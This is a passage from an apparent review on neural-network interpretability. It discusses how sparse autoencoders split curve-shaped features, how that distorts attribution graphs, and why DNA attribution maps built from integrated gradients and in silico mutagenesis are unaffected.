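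Gurnee and colleagues call the effect of splitting a "complexity tax", meaning that an attribution graph can be correct but needlessly hard to understand. Adding up the credit of all the features on one curve would remove the distortion in both examples above, but this requires knowing which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues recovered such groups in their artificial data by using which features tended to be active together or to exclude each other. They warn that the method is less reliable when single features respond to several concepts.

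The experiments have measured how autoencoders divide up curves and how interventions on whole curves change a model's output. No study seems to have measured how much credit an attribution method misplaces because of this division. The line-break task would allow such a measurement. Replacing one count with another gives the true effect on the prediction, which researchers could compare with the attribution scores of the ten features, singly and together.

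Splitting would not affect the attribution maps used for DNA, because integrated gradients and in silico mutagenesis score input letters without an autoencoder. The risk arises only when researchers attribute a prediction to learned features inside the network. Even without an autoencoder, a small network can divide a period among several filters, and ranking the filters one at a time could then underrate the period too.
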